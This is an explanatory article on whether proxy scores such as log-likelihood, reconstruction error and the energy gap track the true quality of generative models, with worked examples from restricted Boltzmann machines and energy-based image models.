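# How well proxy evaluation scores track the properties of generative models that matter

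## What is a proxy score, and what is it supposed to stand for?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and then produces new examples of the same kind. The examples it learns from come from an unknown probability distribution, called the data distribution, and the model has its own distribution, which should resemble the data distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search for the parameters that minimize the discrepancy between the two distributions.

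A proxy score is a quantity that people measure in place of a target property, which is what they want the score to indicate but is harder to measure. For example, nobody can directly measure how far a model's distribution is from the distribution of all photographs, because nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs. It is no easier to observe in advance how a model will behave once thousands of strangers use it. Developers instead measure something more convenient, such as how accurately the model reconstructs an input, how much probability it gives to new examples, or how many test questions it answers correctly.

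### The main kinds of generative model

Which scores a developer can compute depends partly on the kind of model, and most of all on whether the developer can calculate the model's likelihood, the probability it gives to a particular example.

An autoregressive language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to those tokens gives its exact probability for the whole text. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes one other way to compute exact likelihoods, the normalising flow, which turns simple noise into data through a series of reversible transformations.

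A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an input into a short numerical code and reconstructs the input from that code. It generates new data by decoding a random code. A diffusion model learns to remove noise in small steps and generates data by starting from pure noise. Lai and colleagues class both as models with an approximate likelihood, because their usual training objective gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood rather than its exact value.

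A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real data. The generator improves by fooling the discriminator. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, calls such models implicit because they can generate samples but don't provide a likelihood function.

An energy-based model gives every possible input a number, its energy, and low energy means high probability. These models are attractive because almost any neural network can serve as the energy function. However, computing an exact likelihood and drawing an exact sample are both intractable in general, according to *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021).

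### Log-likelihood and the two divergences

Pictures of two pixels, each black or white, can illustrate the remaining definitions. Only four such pictures exist. In the data, 49 per cent of pictures are all black, 49 per cent are all white, and the two mixed pictures make up 1 per cent each. All black and all white are the modes of this distribution, which are regions of high probability separated by regions of low probability.

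Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to held-out data, meaning examples that its developers kept out of training. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If P is the data distribution and Q the model, the log-likelihood approaches

Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

as the held-out set grows. An "even" model that gives each picture a probability of 0.25 scores ln 0.25, or −1.39 nats. A "one-sided" model that gives 0.97 to all black and 0.01 to everything else does well on the black half of the data and very badly on the white half, and scores −2.36. The best possible score is −0.79, which only a model identical to the data distribution reaches.

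The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

The forward KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is zero when the data distribution P and the model distribution Q are the same. It grows large when the model gives little probability to something that occurs in the data, and is infinite when the model gives it no probability at all. The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), averages over the model's own outputs and grows large when the model produces things that hardly ever occur in the data.

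| Model | All black | Each mixed picture | All white | Log-likelihood | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | −0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| One-sided | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −2.36 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The two directions rank the flawed models differently. Half of the even model's pictures are mixed, which is rare in reality, but it misses nothing. The one-sided model produces mixed pictures exactly as often as they appear in the data, but it almost never produces a white one. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) calls the two virtues precision, the ability to generate plausible samples, and recall, the ability to generate every mode of the data.

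A model's log-likelihood equals the negative of the data's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the data are, minus the model's forward divergence. In the table, the entropy is 0.79, so each model's log-likelihood is −0.79 minus its forward divergence. Raising the log-likelihood therefore lowers the forward divergence. Nobody knows the entropy of real photographs, so log-likelihoods can show that one model is closer to the data than another, but not how far away either is.

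Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argues that the reverse divergence is closer to what people care about when they look at samples. He assumes that a person finds a sample convincing when it is unsurprising, and that people have an accurate sense of what natural images or sentences are like. Under those assumptions, together with a demand for variety, the reverse divergence is the ideal objective. Both assumptions are idealisations, and he proposes the reverse divergence as a way of thinking about perceived quality, since it is not practical to train on. Computing it requires the probability of each generated sample under the data distribution, which is unknown. The forward divergence requires only real examples and a model whose probabilities can be computed, which largely explains why log-likelihood became the default score.

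Language model training commonly uses both directions of the divergence. Initial training on text minimises the forward divergence, which, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, forces the model to keep some probability on everything in the training text. A later stage adjusts the model to human preferences, and the common methods for doing this use the reverse divergence. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this direction as mode-seeking, meaning that it favours concentrating on some modes over covering them all. This second stage no longer trains the model to match the distribution of text that people write.

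### Partition functions and Markov chains

An energy-based model turns the energy E(x) of an input into a probability by the rule

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs.

The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−energy) over all possible pictures. It is easy to compute for pictures of two black-or-white pixels. If the all-black and all-white pictures have an energy of 0 and the two mixed ones have an energy of 3.89, the exponentials are 1, 1, 0.0204 and 0.0204, and Z is 2.04. Dividing each exponential by Z gives the pictures' probabilities, which are 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. But there are 2^784, or roughly 10^236, possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and no computer can add up that many terms to compute Z, which the likelihood requires.

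Comparing the probabilities of two inputs is still easy, because Z cancels when one is divided by the other. This also makes it possible to sample from the model without knowing Z. One way to do this is with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. For the two-pixel model, the chain starts with any picture, then repeatedly picks one of the pixels at random and redraws it using the model's probabilities for that pixel given the other. In the long run, the chain visits each picture in proportion to its probability under the model.

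A chain can take many steps to approach the model's own probabilities. From an all-black picture, a step has a 2 per cent chance of producing a mixed one, and from there the chain is equally likely to return to black or go on to white. The chance of being at the white picture is about 8 per cent after 10 steps from black and 42 per cent after 100, while the model's own probability is 49 per cent. If the mixed pictures are a hundred times rarer, at 0.01 per cent each, the chance after 100 steps is only about 1 per cent. The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs before its state no longer depends, to within a small tolerance, on where it started. It grows as the regions between modes become less probable. *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports that the difficulty of moving between modes separated by vast areas of low probability is a suspected reason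 why energy-based models had fallen behind their competitors.

Slow mixing harms training as well as sampling. Song and Kingma show that gradient ascent on the likelihood lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples from the model, so every training step needs fresh samples. Contrastive divergence, a popular shortcut, takes them from short chains that start at the data.

### Likelihood, faithful sampling and safe behaviour

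A proxy score is meant to indicate one of three target properties. Likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to real examples. Faithful sampling means that the model's outputs are as plausible and varied as real data, with each kind of output appearing in the right proportion. Safe behaviour means that the outputs, when used, don't harm the person asking or anyone else.

A model can have any of these without the others. The two-pixel energy-based model has exactly the right probabilities, so its likelihood is as high as it can be, and yet anyone who samples from it with ten-step chains from the black picture gets white about one time in twelve when it should be one in two. A GAN could in principle produce flawless samples while offering no probability for any picture whatever. (Even where a model reports exact probabilities and draws exact samples, the quality of the two can come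 apart.)

Safety is separate from both likelihood and sample fidelity. A language model that matched its training text perfectly would have the best possible likelihood and faithful samples, but it would produce insults about as often as they appear in that text. A program that answers every request with the same polite refusal never insults anyone, but it is worthless as a model of language because it gives zero probability to nearly every sentence ever written.

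The three also differ in how they can be defined. Likelihood has a formula and faithful sampling has a mathematical ideal, and the difficulty is in computing them. Safe behaviour has no formula until somebody decides what counts as harm. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) takes the example of text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first has to choose the groups and a definition, then tie the definition to something observable, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease, and only then choose people or a classifier to count those sentences. The count can be wrong because the classifier is poor or, even with a perfect classifier, because the list of patterns leaves out common slurs. A reconstruction error or an estimated likelihood is much more prone to the first kind of mistake than to the second.

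Likelihood can be either the proxy or the target. When an energy-based model is too large for its normalizing constant Z to be computed, the true log-likelihood is the target, and reconstruction error or an estimate of the likelihood is the proxy. When a language model's log-likelihood can be computed exactly, it is the proxy, and the target is good writing or correct answers.

### Ranking, training and optimisation

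A score can "track" its target in several senses. It may rank different finished models in order of the target property. It may follow one model through training, rising and falling with the target. Or the target may keep improving when people train or select models to get the highest score. Testing the first claim requires a varied collection of finished models, the second requires a series of checkpoints (copies of one model saved at successive stages of training), and the third requires models that have been trained or selected for a high score.

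The two-pixel pictures show how the claims differ. Suppose an evaluator cannot compute likelihoods and instead measures plausibility as the share of generated pictures whose two pixels have the same colour.

| Model | All black | Each mixed picture | All white | Plausibility score | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | −1.39 |
| Loose | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 70% | −1.07 |
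| Close | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 90% | −0.84 |
| Exact | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 98% | −0.79 |
| Overshot | 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 | 99.98% | −0.86 |
| One-sided | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% | −2.36 |

The score ranks the even, loose, close and exact models perfectly. But if a single model passes through the even, loose and close distributions during training and then collapses into the one-sided one, the score climbs at every checkpoint, from 50 to 98 per cent, while the log-likelihood improves at first and then drops to the worst value in the table. This happens because the score depends only on how many pictures are mixed, which was all that varied among the first four models. In the training run, the balance of black and white varied too.

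Real comparisons have the same weakness. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, discuss a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with higher likelihood tended to produce samples that fooled human observers more often. The experiment used small image patches, and every model was trained to minimise the forward divergence. Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation may disappear for models with another training objective, or simply for a different set of models.

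Optimising for a proxy score causes a separate problem. The only way to raise the exact model's plausibility score is to remove mixed pictures that occur in the data. The overshot model gains almost two percentage points but has a lower log-likelihood than the close one. At a score of 100 per cent, the log-likelihood is minus infinity. The score was a good guide until someone tried to maximise it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Borji lists seven properties of a good GAN score, including agreement with human rankings, but none of them covers what happens once developers train against the score.

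Success in the other senses does not guarantee a correct ranking either. The lower bound that a VAE reports differs from its true log-likelihood by a gap that depends on how closely the encoder approximates the true posterior. If one VAE has a log-likelihood of −85 nats and a gap of 4, and another has a log-likelihood of −87 and a gap of 1, their bounds are −89 and −88, so the worse model has the better bound. This can happen even if each gap stays constant during training, in which case the bound exactly tracks changes in each model's log-likelihood.

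Both KL divergences reach zero only when the model equals the data distribution, so Huszár notes that minimising either one would recover that distribution, given a flexible enough model and enough data. However, the two divergences rank the even and the one-sided model in opposite orders. This matters because real models never match the data distribution exactly, so they have to be compared at scores above zero.

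## Does low reconstruction error show that an energy-based model has learned the data?

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is an energy-based model with two layers of units, each of which is either on or off. The visible units hold the data, for example one black-or-white pixel each, and the hidden units respond to patterns among the pixels. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect to each other, hence "restricted". RBMs became popular after 2006 as the building blocks of deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network. Other models have since replaced them for generating images and text, but RBMs are still a good place to start because the partition function of a small RBM can be calculated exactly. This allowed researchers to compare a convenient score, such as reconstruction error, with the true log-likelihood.

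The convenient score was reconstruction error, the difference between an image and the RBM's reconstruction of it. A researcher gives the RBM an image, computes the hidden units' values, and redraws the image from those values alone. It seems reasonable to expect that a model that can redraw its training images has learned what they look like, and many people used the error to decide when to stop training.

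### How contrastive divergence trains an RBM

Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, writes the energy of an image v together with hidden states h as

E(v, h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ and hⱼ are 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off. Each unit has a bias (aᵢ or bⱼ), which determines how readily it turns on by itself, and each connection has a weight wᵢⱼ. A large positive weight lowers the energy when both its units are on, which makes that combination more probable. The probability of an image is the sum of exp(−E) over all hidden states, divided by the partition function Z.

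Because units in the same layer aren't connected to each other, each hidden unit's state depends only on the image. The unit turns on with probability σ(bⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The visible units depend on the hidden units in the same way. We can therefore resample the whole hidden layer at once and then the whole visible layer, which together make one step of the RBM's Markov chain.

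The exact rule for improving a weight is short:

∂ log p(v) / ∂wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model

The data average is how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together when the visible units hold training images. The model average is how often they are on together in the model's own samples. If the data average is higher, the weight between them should go up. One pass through the training images gives the data average. The model average takes much more computation, because every update needs new samples from a chain that has run long enough to mix.

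Contrastive divergence with k steps (CD-k) uses a very short chain instead:

1. Set the visible units to a training image and calculate each hidden unit's probability of being on. Multiply these probabilities by the pixel values to get the data average.
2. Draw the hidden states at random from their probabilities.
3. Draw a new image from the hidden states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, each time starting from the newest image, until the chain has produced k images.
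5. Calculate the same products for the last image, subtract them from the data average, and change each weight by a small multiple of the difference.

After k steps the chain has usually not reached the model's own distribution. The last image still resembles the training image it started from, so CD-k gives a biased estimate of the gradient. Fischer and Igel's tutorial *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2014) gives an upper bound on the average error in the gradient for any one parameter:

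½ |q − p| (1 − e^(−(m+n)Δ))^k

In this formula, q is the distribution of the training data, p is the model's distribution, and |q − p| is the sum of the absolute differences between them. The numbers of visible and hidden units are m and n, and Δ is the largest absolute input that any unit can receive. Increasing k lowers the bound, but increasing the weights raises Δ and pushes the bracket towards 1. A few extra steps then barely help, because a unit with a very large input turns on with a probability close to 0 or 1, and each redraw almost always repeats the previous state.

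Most training methods follow the slope, or gradient, of some function, which a researcher can plot to track training. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved that the CD-1 update is not the gradient of any function. Without such a function, people looked for another number to plot, and reconstruction error was the obvious candidate because the image CD-1 produces in step 3 is already a reconstruction.

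### Why the error can fall while the model gets worse

The score has several versions. Hinton takes the squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels, while Tieleman (2007), in *Some investigations into energy-based models*, counts the pixels that differ.

Hinton considers reconstruction error a very poor measure of progress and advises, "Use it but don't trust it." The error depends on both how far the model's distribution is from the data and how fast the Markov chain mixes, and both change during training. A chain that hardly moves will return almost exactly the image it started from, whatever the model's distribution looks like. Weights tend to grow during training and larger weights slow the chain down, so the error can fall even if the model's distribution gets no closer to the data.

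Tieleman had described the effect of large weights three years earlier. He also pointed out that a good model doesn't need to reconstruct individual images well. It can turn one training image into another, as long as the reconstructions, taken together, have the same distribution as the data.

An RBM with one visible unit and one hidden unit is enough to show both problems. We compare three models of data in which the visible unit is on in 90 per cent of cases.

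| Model | Weight | Visible bias | Hidden bias | Probability that the visible unit is on | Log-likelihood (nats) | Wrong reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.20 (ln 9) | 0 | 0.90 | −0.33 | 18% |
| B | 10 | −5 | −5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.3% |
| C | 10 | −2.80 (ln 9 − 5) | −5 | 0.90 | −0.33 | 1.3% |

In model A the weight is zero, so the hidden unit carries no information about the visible one. The visible unit turns on 90 per cent of the time, which fits the data perfectly. But each reconstruction is drawn independently of the original, so in 9 per cent of cases the original is on and the reconstruction is off, and in another 9 per cent the original is off and the reconstruction is on.

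In model B the energy is 0 when the two units agree and 5 when they disagree. The units therefore nearly always agree, and they are equally likely to be both on or both off. The model describes the data no better than a coin toss, and its log-likelihood is 0.37 nats below model A's. Yet its reconstruction is wrong only 1.3 per cent of the time, because the hidden unit copies the visible unit with probability σ(5), or 99.3 per cent, and the visible unit copies it back with the same probability.

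Model C has the same weight and hidden bias as model B, but its higher visible bias makes it fit the data perfectly. It gives the data the same probabilities as model A does, yet its reconstruction error is one-fourteenth of model A's. Its error is nearly the same as that of model B, which has the wrong distribution. In this example, therefore, reconstruction error depends almost entirely on the weight.

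CD-1 would also do very little to repair model B. The exact gradient for the visible bias is the share of the data in which the unit is on minus the share of the model's samples in which it is on, or 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. CD-1 replaces the model's samples with reconstructions, which start from the data and nearly always copy it, so the visible unit is on in 88.9 per cent of them. CD-1 therefore estimates the gradient as 0.90 − 0.889 = 0.011, about one thirty-eighth of the correct value. The updates to the weight and the hidden bias are too small by about the same factor. For this model with k = 1, the bound in Fischer and Igel's tutorial is 0.40 and the actual error is 0.39, so the error is nearly as large as the bound allows.

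Lengthening the chain improves the gradient estimate slowly. Each step closes less than 3 per cent of the remaining gap between the chain's probability and the model's own probability of 50 per cent, so halving the gap takes about 26 steps. CD-10, which runs ten steps, would recover just under a quarter of the true gradient.

A low error goes with weak updates in larger RBMs too. The CD-1 update to a pixel's bias is proportional to the difference between how often the pixel is on in the data and how often it is on in the reconstructions. That difference can't be larger than the share of images in which the reconstruction gets the pixel wrong. So a very low reconstruction error guarantees that CD-1 has nearly stopped changing the visible biases, which may be because the model matches the data or because the Gibbs chain barely moves from where it starts.

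### Comparisons with the exact likelihood

In model B, CD-1 pushes every parameter in the right direction, but in larger models its bias can slow training and even make the log-likelihood start to fall.

Tieleman trained an RBM with 20 hidden units on images of handwritten twos. Twenty hidden units have about a million joint states, few enough for a computer to sum over, so he could calculate the true likelihood of held-out images during training. The likelihood peaked partway through, but the reconstruction error on the same images kept falling, so a rise in error could not have been used to decide when to stop.

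In *Empirical Analysis of the Divergence of Gibbs Sampling Based Learning Algorithms*, Fischer and Igel (2010) tested CD and two refinements of it on artificial datasets. The refinements were persistent CD, which continues the chain from one update to the next instead of restarting it at the data, and a variant with extra parameters meant to speed up mixing. All three methods can cause the log-likelihood to fall steadily during training. This seems to happen especially when the data distribution is difficult for the RBM to learn, and watching for a rise in the reconstruction error does not detect it.

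Two of the artificial datasets come up repeatedly in this work. Bars and Stripes consists of 4 by 4 pixel pictures in which either every row or every column is a single colour. Only 30 of the 65,536 possible pictures qualify. The Labeled Shifter Ensemble consists of 19-bit strings. Each contains an arbitrary 8-bit pattern, a 3-bit code, and the same pattern again, shifted left, shifted right or unchanged depending on the code. The dataset contains 768 of the 524,288 possible strings. In both cases, a computer can go through every possible input, and a good model should clearly divide nearly all of the probability equally among the examples in the dataset.

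Fischer and Igel's tutorial plots the exact log-likelihood of an RBM with 16 hidden units as it trains on Bars and Stripes, with chains of between 1 and 100 steps. When the chains are too short, the log-likelihood rises at first and then declines steadily. Longer chains lead to a higher peak and a gentler decline, but they take longer to run. 1,000 updates took 0.14 seconds with one-step chains (CD-1) and 0.8 seconds with ten-step chains (CD-10). The tutorial attributes the decline to the growing weights, which make the chain mix more slowly and so make the gradient estimates increasingly biased.

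If large weights are the trouble, weight decay can help by shrinking every weight slightly at each update. In the tutorial's experiments with CD-1, a decay strength of 0.0005 prevented the decline. A strength ten times lower was too weak, and a strength a hundred times higher kept the model stuck at a low likelihood. The right setting is therefore hard to find, especially for someone who can't measure the likelihood.

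Buchaca Prats and colleagues (2013), in *Stopping Criteria in Contrastive Divergence*, compared reconstruction error with likelihood in RBMs trained on Bars and Stripes and on the Labeled Shifter Ensemble for 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The likelihood rose and then fell, while the reconstruction error fell and leveled off. Someone watching only the error would have thought training had converged, even though the best model had come earlier in the run.

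Romero Merino, Mazzanti Castrillejo and Delgado Pin (2015), in *A Neighbourhood-Based Stopping Criterion for Contrastive Divergence Learning*, found the same pattern on these datasets and on four sets of randomly generated examples. But they used no weight decay, and they deliberately picked learning rates that would make the likelihood deteriorate, because they wanted a clear peak to look for. The learning rate seems to matter a good deal. *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning* (2010) reports that a suitable one was enough to obtain good models, and that faster learning carries a higher risk of divergence. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can deteriorate without the reconstruction error showing it. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happened to people who trained RBMs with sensible settings, which nobody could check for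 large RBMs.

### A score in which the partition function cancels

Buchaca Prats and colleagues proposed instead monitoring the probability of the training data divided by the probability of some other set of inputs, so that Z cancels. Each input then requires only the sum of exp(−E) over the hidden states. In an RBM, the time to compute this sum grows only linearly with the number of hidden units.

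The difficulty is choosing the other inputs. Romero Merino and colleagues use the neighbours of the training data:

ξ = (geometric mean of P over the training images) / (average of P over the images in D)

The set D contains every image that differs from some training image in at most d pixels, including the training images. Each probability is a computable number divided by Z. The geometric mean in the numerator and the ordinary average in the denominator therefore each contain one factor of 1/Z, and these factors cancel.

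The logarithm of the numerator is the average log-likelihood of the training data, so the ratio will follow the likelihood as long as the denominator stays fairly stable. According to Romero Merino and colleagues, the denominator does tend to stay stable when CD goes wrong, because a few of the training images take most of the probability from the others while the total for the neighbourhood stays about the same. Suppose four training images have a probability of 0.20 each, and further training changes this to 0.39 for two of them and 0.01 for the other two. Their total is still 0.80, but their geometric mean drops from 0.20 to 0.06 and the log-likelihood from −1.61 to −2.77. The ratio would fall by more than two thirds. The reconstruction error need not change if the chain still returns each of the four images to itself.

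On a random dataset with 10 binary inputs, the ratio peaked in the right place for every neighbourhood of d = 1 or more. It failed with d = 0, where D contains only the training data, so the neighbours do add information. Bars and Stripes and the Labeled Shifter Ensemble needed larger neighbourhoods. The best value of d depends on the dataset, and Romero Merino and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose it in advance. This is a problem because they could tell which values worked only by comparing the ratio with the exact likelihood, which the ratio's intended users don't have.

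Neighbourhoods also grow very quickly with distance. For a training set of 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, there can be about 18 billion images that differ from a training image in at most two pixels. Romero Merino and colleagues therefore also tried a random sample of neighbours no larger than the training set. With CD-1, the ratio computed from this sample kept the main features of the ratio computed from the full neighbourhood, though it was less robust.

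A more basic problem is that the original ratio failed when Buchaca Prats and colleagues trained with CD-10. Longer chains generally produce better RBMs, so a criterion that fails with them is useful mainly for training with the shortest chains, which takes the least computation but is the most biased.

Hinton recommends a different comparison in which Z also cancels. The free energy of an image is −ln Σ exp(−E), summed over the hidden states, and it equals the negative log-probability of the image minus ln Z. If the average free energy of held-out images rises relative to that of the training images, the model is overfitting, or fitting peculiarities of its training set. This check is useful, but it can't detect the failure described above, because Model B gives training data and held-out data the same wrong probabilities and so would show no gap. To estimate the likelihood itself, Hinton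 suggests annealed importance sampling, which uses a chain of intermediate distributions and takes considerably more computation.

### What the error is still good for

Reconstruction error is useful because it takes almost no computation to measure and reveals some gross mistakes. According to Hinton, it should fall quickly and consistently at the start of training and more slowly afterwards. If the learning rate is much too high, the error usually shoots up, and the weights may explode. He treats any large increase as a bad sign unless it is temporary and comes from a deliberate change in the training settings.

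Small changes in reconstruction error are much less informative. Lowering the learning rate usually makes the error fall noticeably, partly because the updates become less noisy, but Hinton warns that this isn't necessarily a good thing. The level of the error is also a poor guide to fit, since model A fits perfectly and is still wrong 18 per cent of the time. A researcher can reasonably stop a run because the error has suddenly jumped, but choosing the best of several models by their errors would be a mistake, since the model with the lowest error might just be the one with the largest weights.

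The score probably deserves more trust when something keeps the weights under control. Tieleman notes that although the error only fell in his experiment, which had no weight decay, it does eventually start to rise when weight decay is present. That fits the explanation in terms of mixing. If the weights can't keep growing, the chain can't keep slowing down, and changes in the error have more to do with changes in fit. He doesn't show that the rise comes at the right moment, though. (Autoencoders are a separate case, because their training directly minimises a reconstruction error.)

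Some physicists still monitor reconstruction error when they train RBMs. Bitaghsir Fadafan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Topological Order from Defect Partition Functions*, trained RBMs with 256 hidden units on simulated states of the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They used persistent CD with slight weight decay. During training they plotted the reconstruction error, the free energy, a loss based on CD, and the pseudo-likelihood, which is the product of each spin's probability given all the others.

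They overstate what the reconstruction error measures when they call it an assessment of "generative fidelity". They take a downward trend to mean that the hidden units capture the correlations needed to reconstruct the data, but Model B reconstructs its data almost perfectly, and half of what it generates is off when only a tenth should be. In Tieleman's experiment, the pseudo-likelihood did better than the reconstruction error but also peaked too late, so it isn't a fully independent check either.

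Still, the paper's conclusions don't depend on these curves. Bitaghsir Fadafan and colleagues also examined the trained RBMs' weights and found the interactions between neighbouring spins there. Where they had reversed some of the interactions in the simulation, the corresponding values in the RBM were reversed too. This is much better evidence that the RBMs learned the structure of the data, though it doesn't establish that they give each state the right probability. They also report that the weights are close to zero, which makes it less likely that a low error is due only to a stuck chain. For a grid of 4 by 4 spins, they went through all 65,536 states to compute other quantities, so they could also have calculated the exact log-likelihood at that size.

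## Can an energy-based model pass its tests and still be the wrong distribution?

Reconstruction error, like many other tests that need little compute, checks an energy-based model only at the training images and the few images that a short chain can reach from them. A model can do well near the data while giving most of its probability to images that look nothing like the data. It can also learn what every mode looks like but divide the probability among the modes wrongly, for example by producing nine times as many ones as eights when the data contain equal numbers. Researchers found both mistakes when they started chains away from the data or ran them for much longer than usual.

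### Starting the chain from random pixels

People who want to see what a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has learned often start its Markov chain at a training image, or show the final images from the chains used in training. In *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021) instead started from random pixels and looked at the images after 10 to 100,000 steps. Their RBMs had 500 hidden units and learned from 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Three of the RBMs were trained with ten chain steps per update and differed only in where those steps began.

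| Training method | Start of each training chain | Estimated log-likelihood | Images from a chain started at random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-10 | A training image | High | No digits, even after 100,000 steps |
| Persistent CD-10 | Where the previous chain ended | Very high | Digits, but only after a very long run |
| Rdm-10 | Random pixels | Poor | Digits within 10 steps, later too many ones |

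Decelle and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood alone is an unreliable guide to how well an RBM generates samples. (They had to estimate it by annealed importance sampling, which has errors of its own.)

The CD-10 machine and the Rdm-10 machine fail for different reasons, though. Contrastive divergence only corrects the model where its short chains go. The usual explanation is that it creates separate wells of low energy around the training images, with barriers between them so high that a chain starting elsewhere never gets in. Log-likelihood can't reveal this because it depends on how much probability the model gives the data, not on whether a chain can reach them. The CD-10 result is therefore strong evidence that the sampler fails, but weaker evidence that the distribution is wrong.

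With Rdm-10 the distribution itself is wrong. A chain started from random pixels produces good digits for a while, then worse samples as it runs longer. Decelle and colleagues saw this in an RBM they trained with 100 random-start steps. After 118 sampling steps its chains produced a fair mix of all ten digits, so anyone who stopped around then would have thought the model excellent. After nearly 200,000 steps almost every image was a vertical 1. This happened whether the chains started from random pixels or from training images, so 1s dominate the model's own distribution.

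Decelle and colleagues therefore distinguish two regimes. If the number of training steps k is larger than the mixing time, the RBM is in equilibrium, and its samples improve steadily as the chain runs and then stay good. If k is smaller, the RBM is out of equilibrium. It has in effect learned a k-step procedure for turning noise into digits, so its samples are best after about k steps and then get worse.

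Mixing time grows during training, so a run can begin in equilibrium and leave it later. With k = 10, the run left equilibrium after roughly 1,000 updates, with k = 500 after about 10,000, and with k = 10,000 only after about 100,000. However, a run of 200,000 updates took less than an hour with k = 10 and about two days with k = 10,000. Decelle and colleagues report the same behaviour on nine datasets, including pictures of clothes, pictures of faces, and human genome data, and they have no doubt that most published RBMs were out of equilibrium.

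They also propose several measures to use alongside log-likelihood. Each compares 1,000 generated samples with 1,000 real ones:

- the error in the covariances between pixels
- the error in the power spectrum, which describes how much coarse and fine detail the images contain
- the adversarial accuracy indicator, which checks how often a sample's nearest neighbour comes from its own set (half the time, if nobody can tell real from generated)
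- a relative entropy, which compares how well the program gzip compresses a half-real, half-generated set and an all-real one.

In a supplement they add third-order correlations, the error in the average energy, and FID, a common image score.

Measuring any of these at only one step of the chain could still mislead, because the Rdm-10 machine does well on them at ten steps and badly much later. Tracking them as the chain runs, from two different starting points, is more informative. If chains started from random pixels and chains started from training images settle on the same values, they probably no longer depend on where they started. In the CD-10 machine, the two sets of chains never settled on the same values, at least late in training.

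Another useful check compares the log-likelihood the model assigns to its own samples with the log-likelihood it assigns to the data. The two agree in equilibrium, but out of equilibrium the value for the samples keeps climbing past the value for the data, so the model assigns much higher probability to its own long-run samples than to real images. The partition function cancels from the difference, as it does in Hinton's free-energy comparison, so this check takes little computation once the samples exist.

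### An energy gap of zero

More recent energy-based models for images use a convolutional neural network as the energy function. Their chains usually follow Langevin dynamics, in which each step moves the image a little way downhill in energy and adds some random noise:

x_new = x − (ε²/2) ∇E(x) + εz

Here ε is the step size, ∇E(x) is the gradient of the energy with respect to the pixels, and z is Gaussian noise. An obvious way to track training is to measure the energy gap, the average energy of the real images minus that of the chain's samples. If the model matches the data and the chain has converged, the gap is zero.

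Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* that the gap gets close to zero after only a few updates, whether or not the chain converges. This happens because training can change how steep the energy function is. When chains start from noise and run for L steps, the gradient settles at a strength where L average steps cover about the distance between a noise image and a real one, so the chain reaches realistic images just as it stops. Doubling L doesn't fix this, because the average step becomes half as long.

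After 100 sampling steps from noise, the models in this study also produced realistic and varied flowers, faces and digits. When the chains ran for much longer, the images became oversaturated and had much lower energy than any real photograph. The models therefore gave far too much probability to pictures unlike anything in the training set. Nijkamp and colleagues found the same defect in every earlier model of this kind that they examined.

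They also trained models on two-dimensional toy data, where they could plot the true density. The short-run samples reproduced it well, but the density defined by the energy function was wrong, with nearly all of its probability in sharp peaks.

A model with bad probabilities can still produce good samples. In a companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) call the result "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" and explain why it works. Suppose the energy is a weighted sum of fixed image features. Training stops changing the weights once each feature has the same average in the short-run samples as in the data. The samples therefore match the data on those averages, even though the long-run distribution doesn't. They recommend treating the 100-step chain as the generator and discarding the energy function.

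That is sensible for anyone who only wants to generate images. But people also use energies to compare how probable two inputs are or to flag unusual ones. Those uses depend on the discarded part, and good short-run samples are no evidence that it works.

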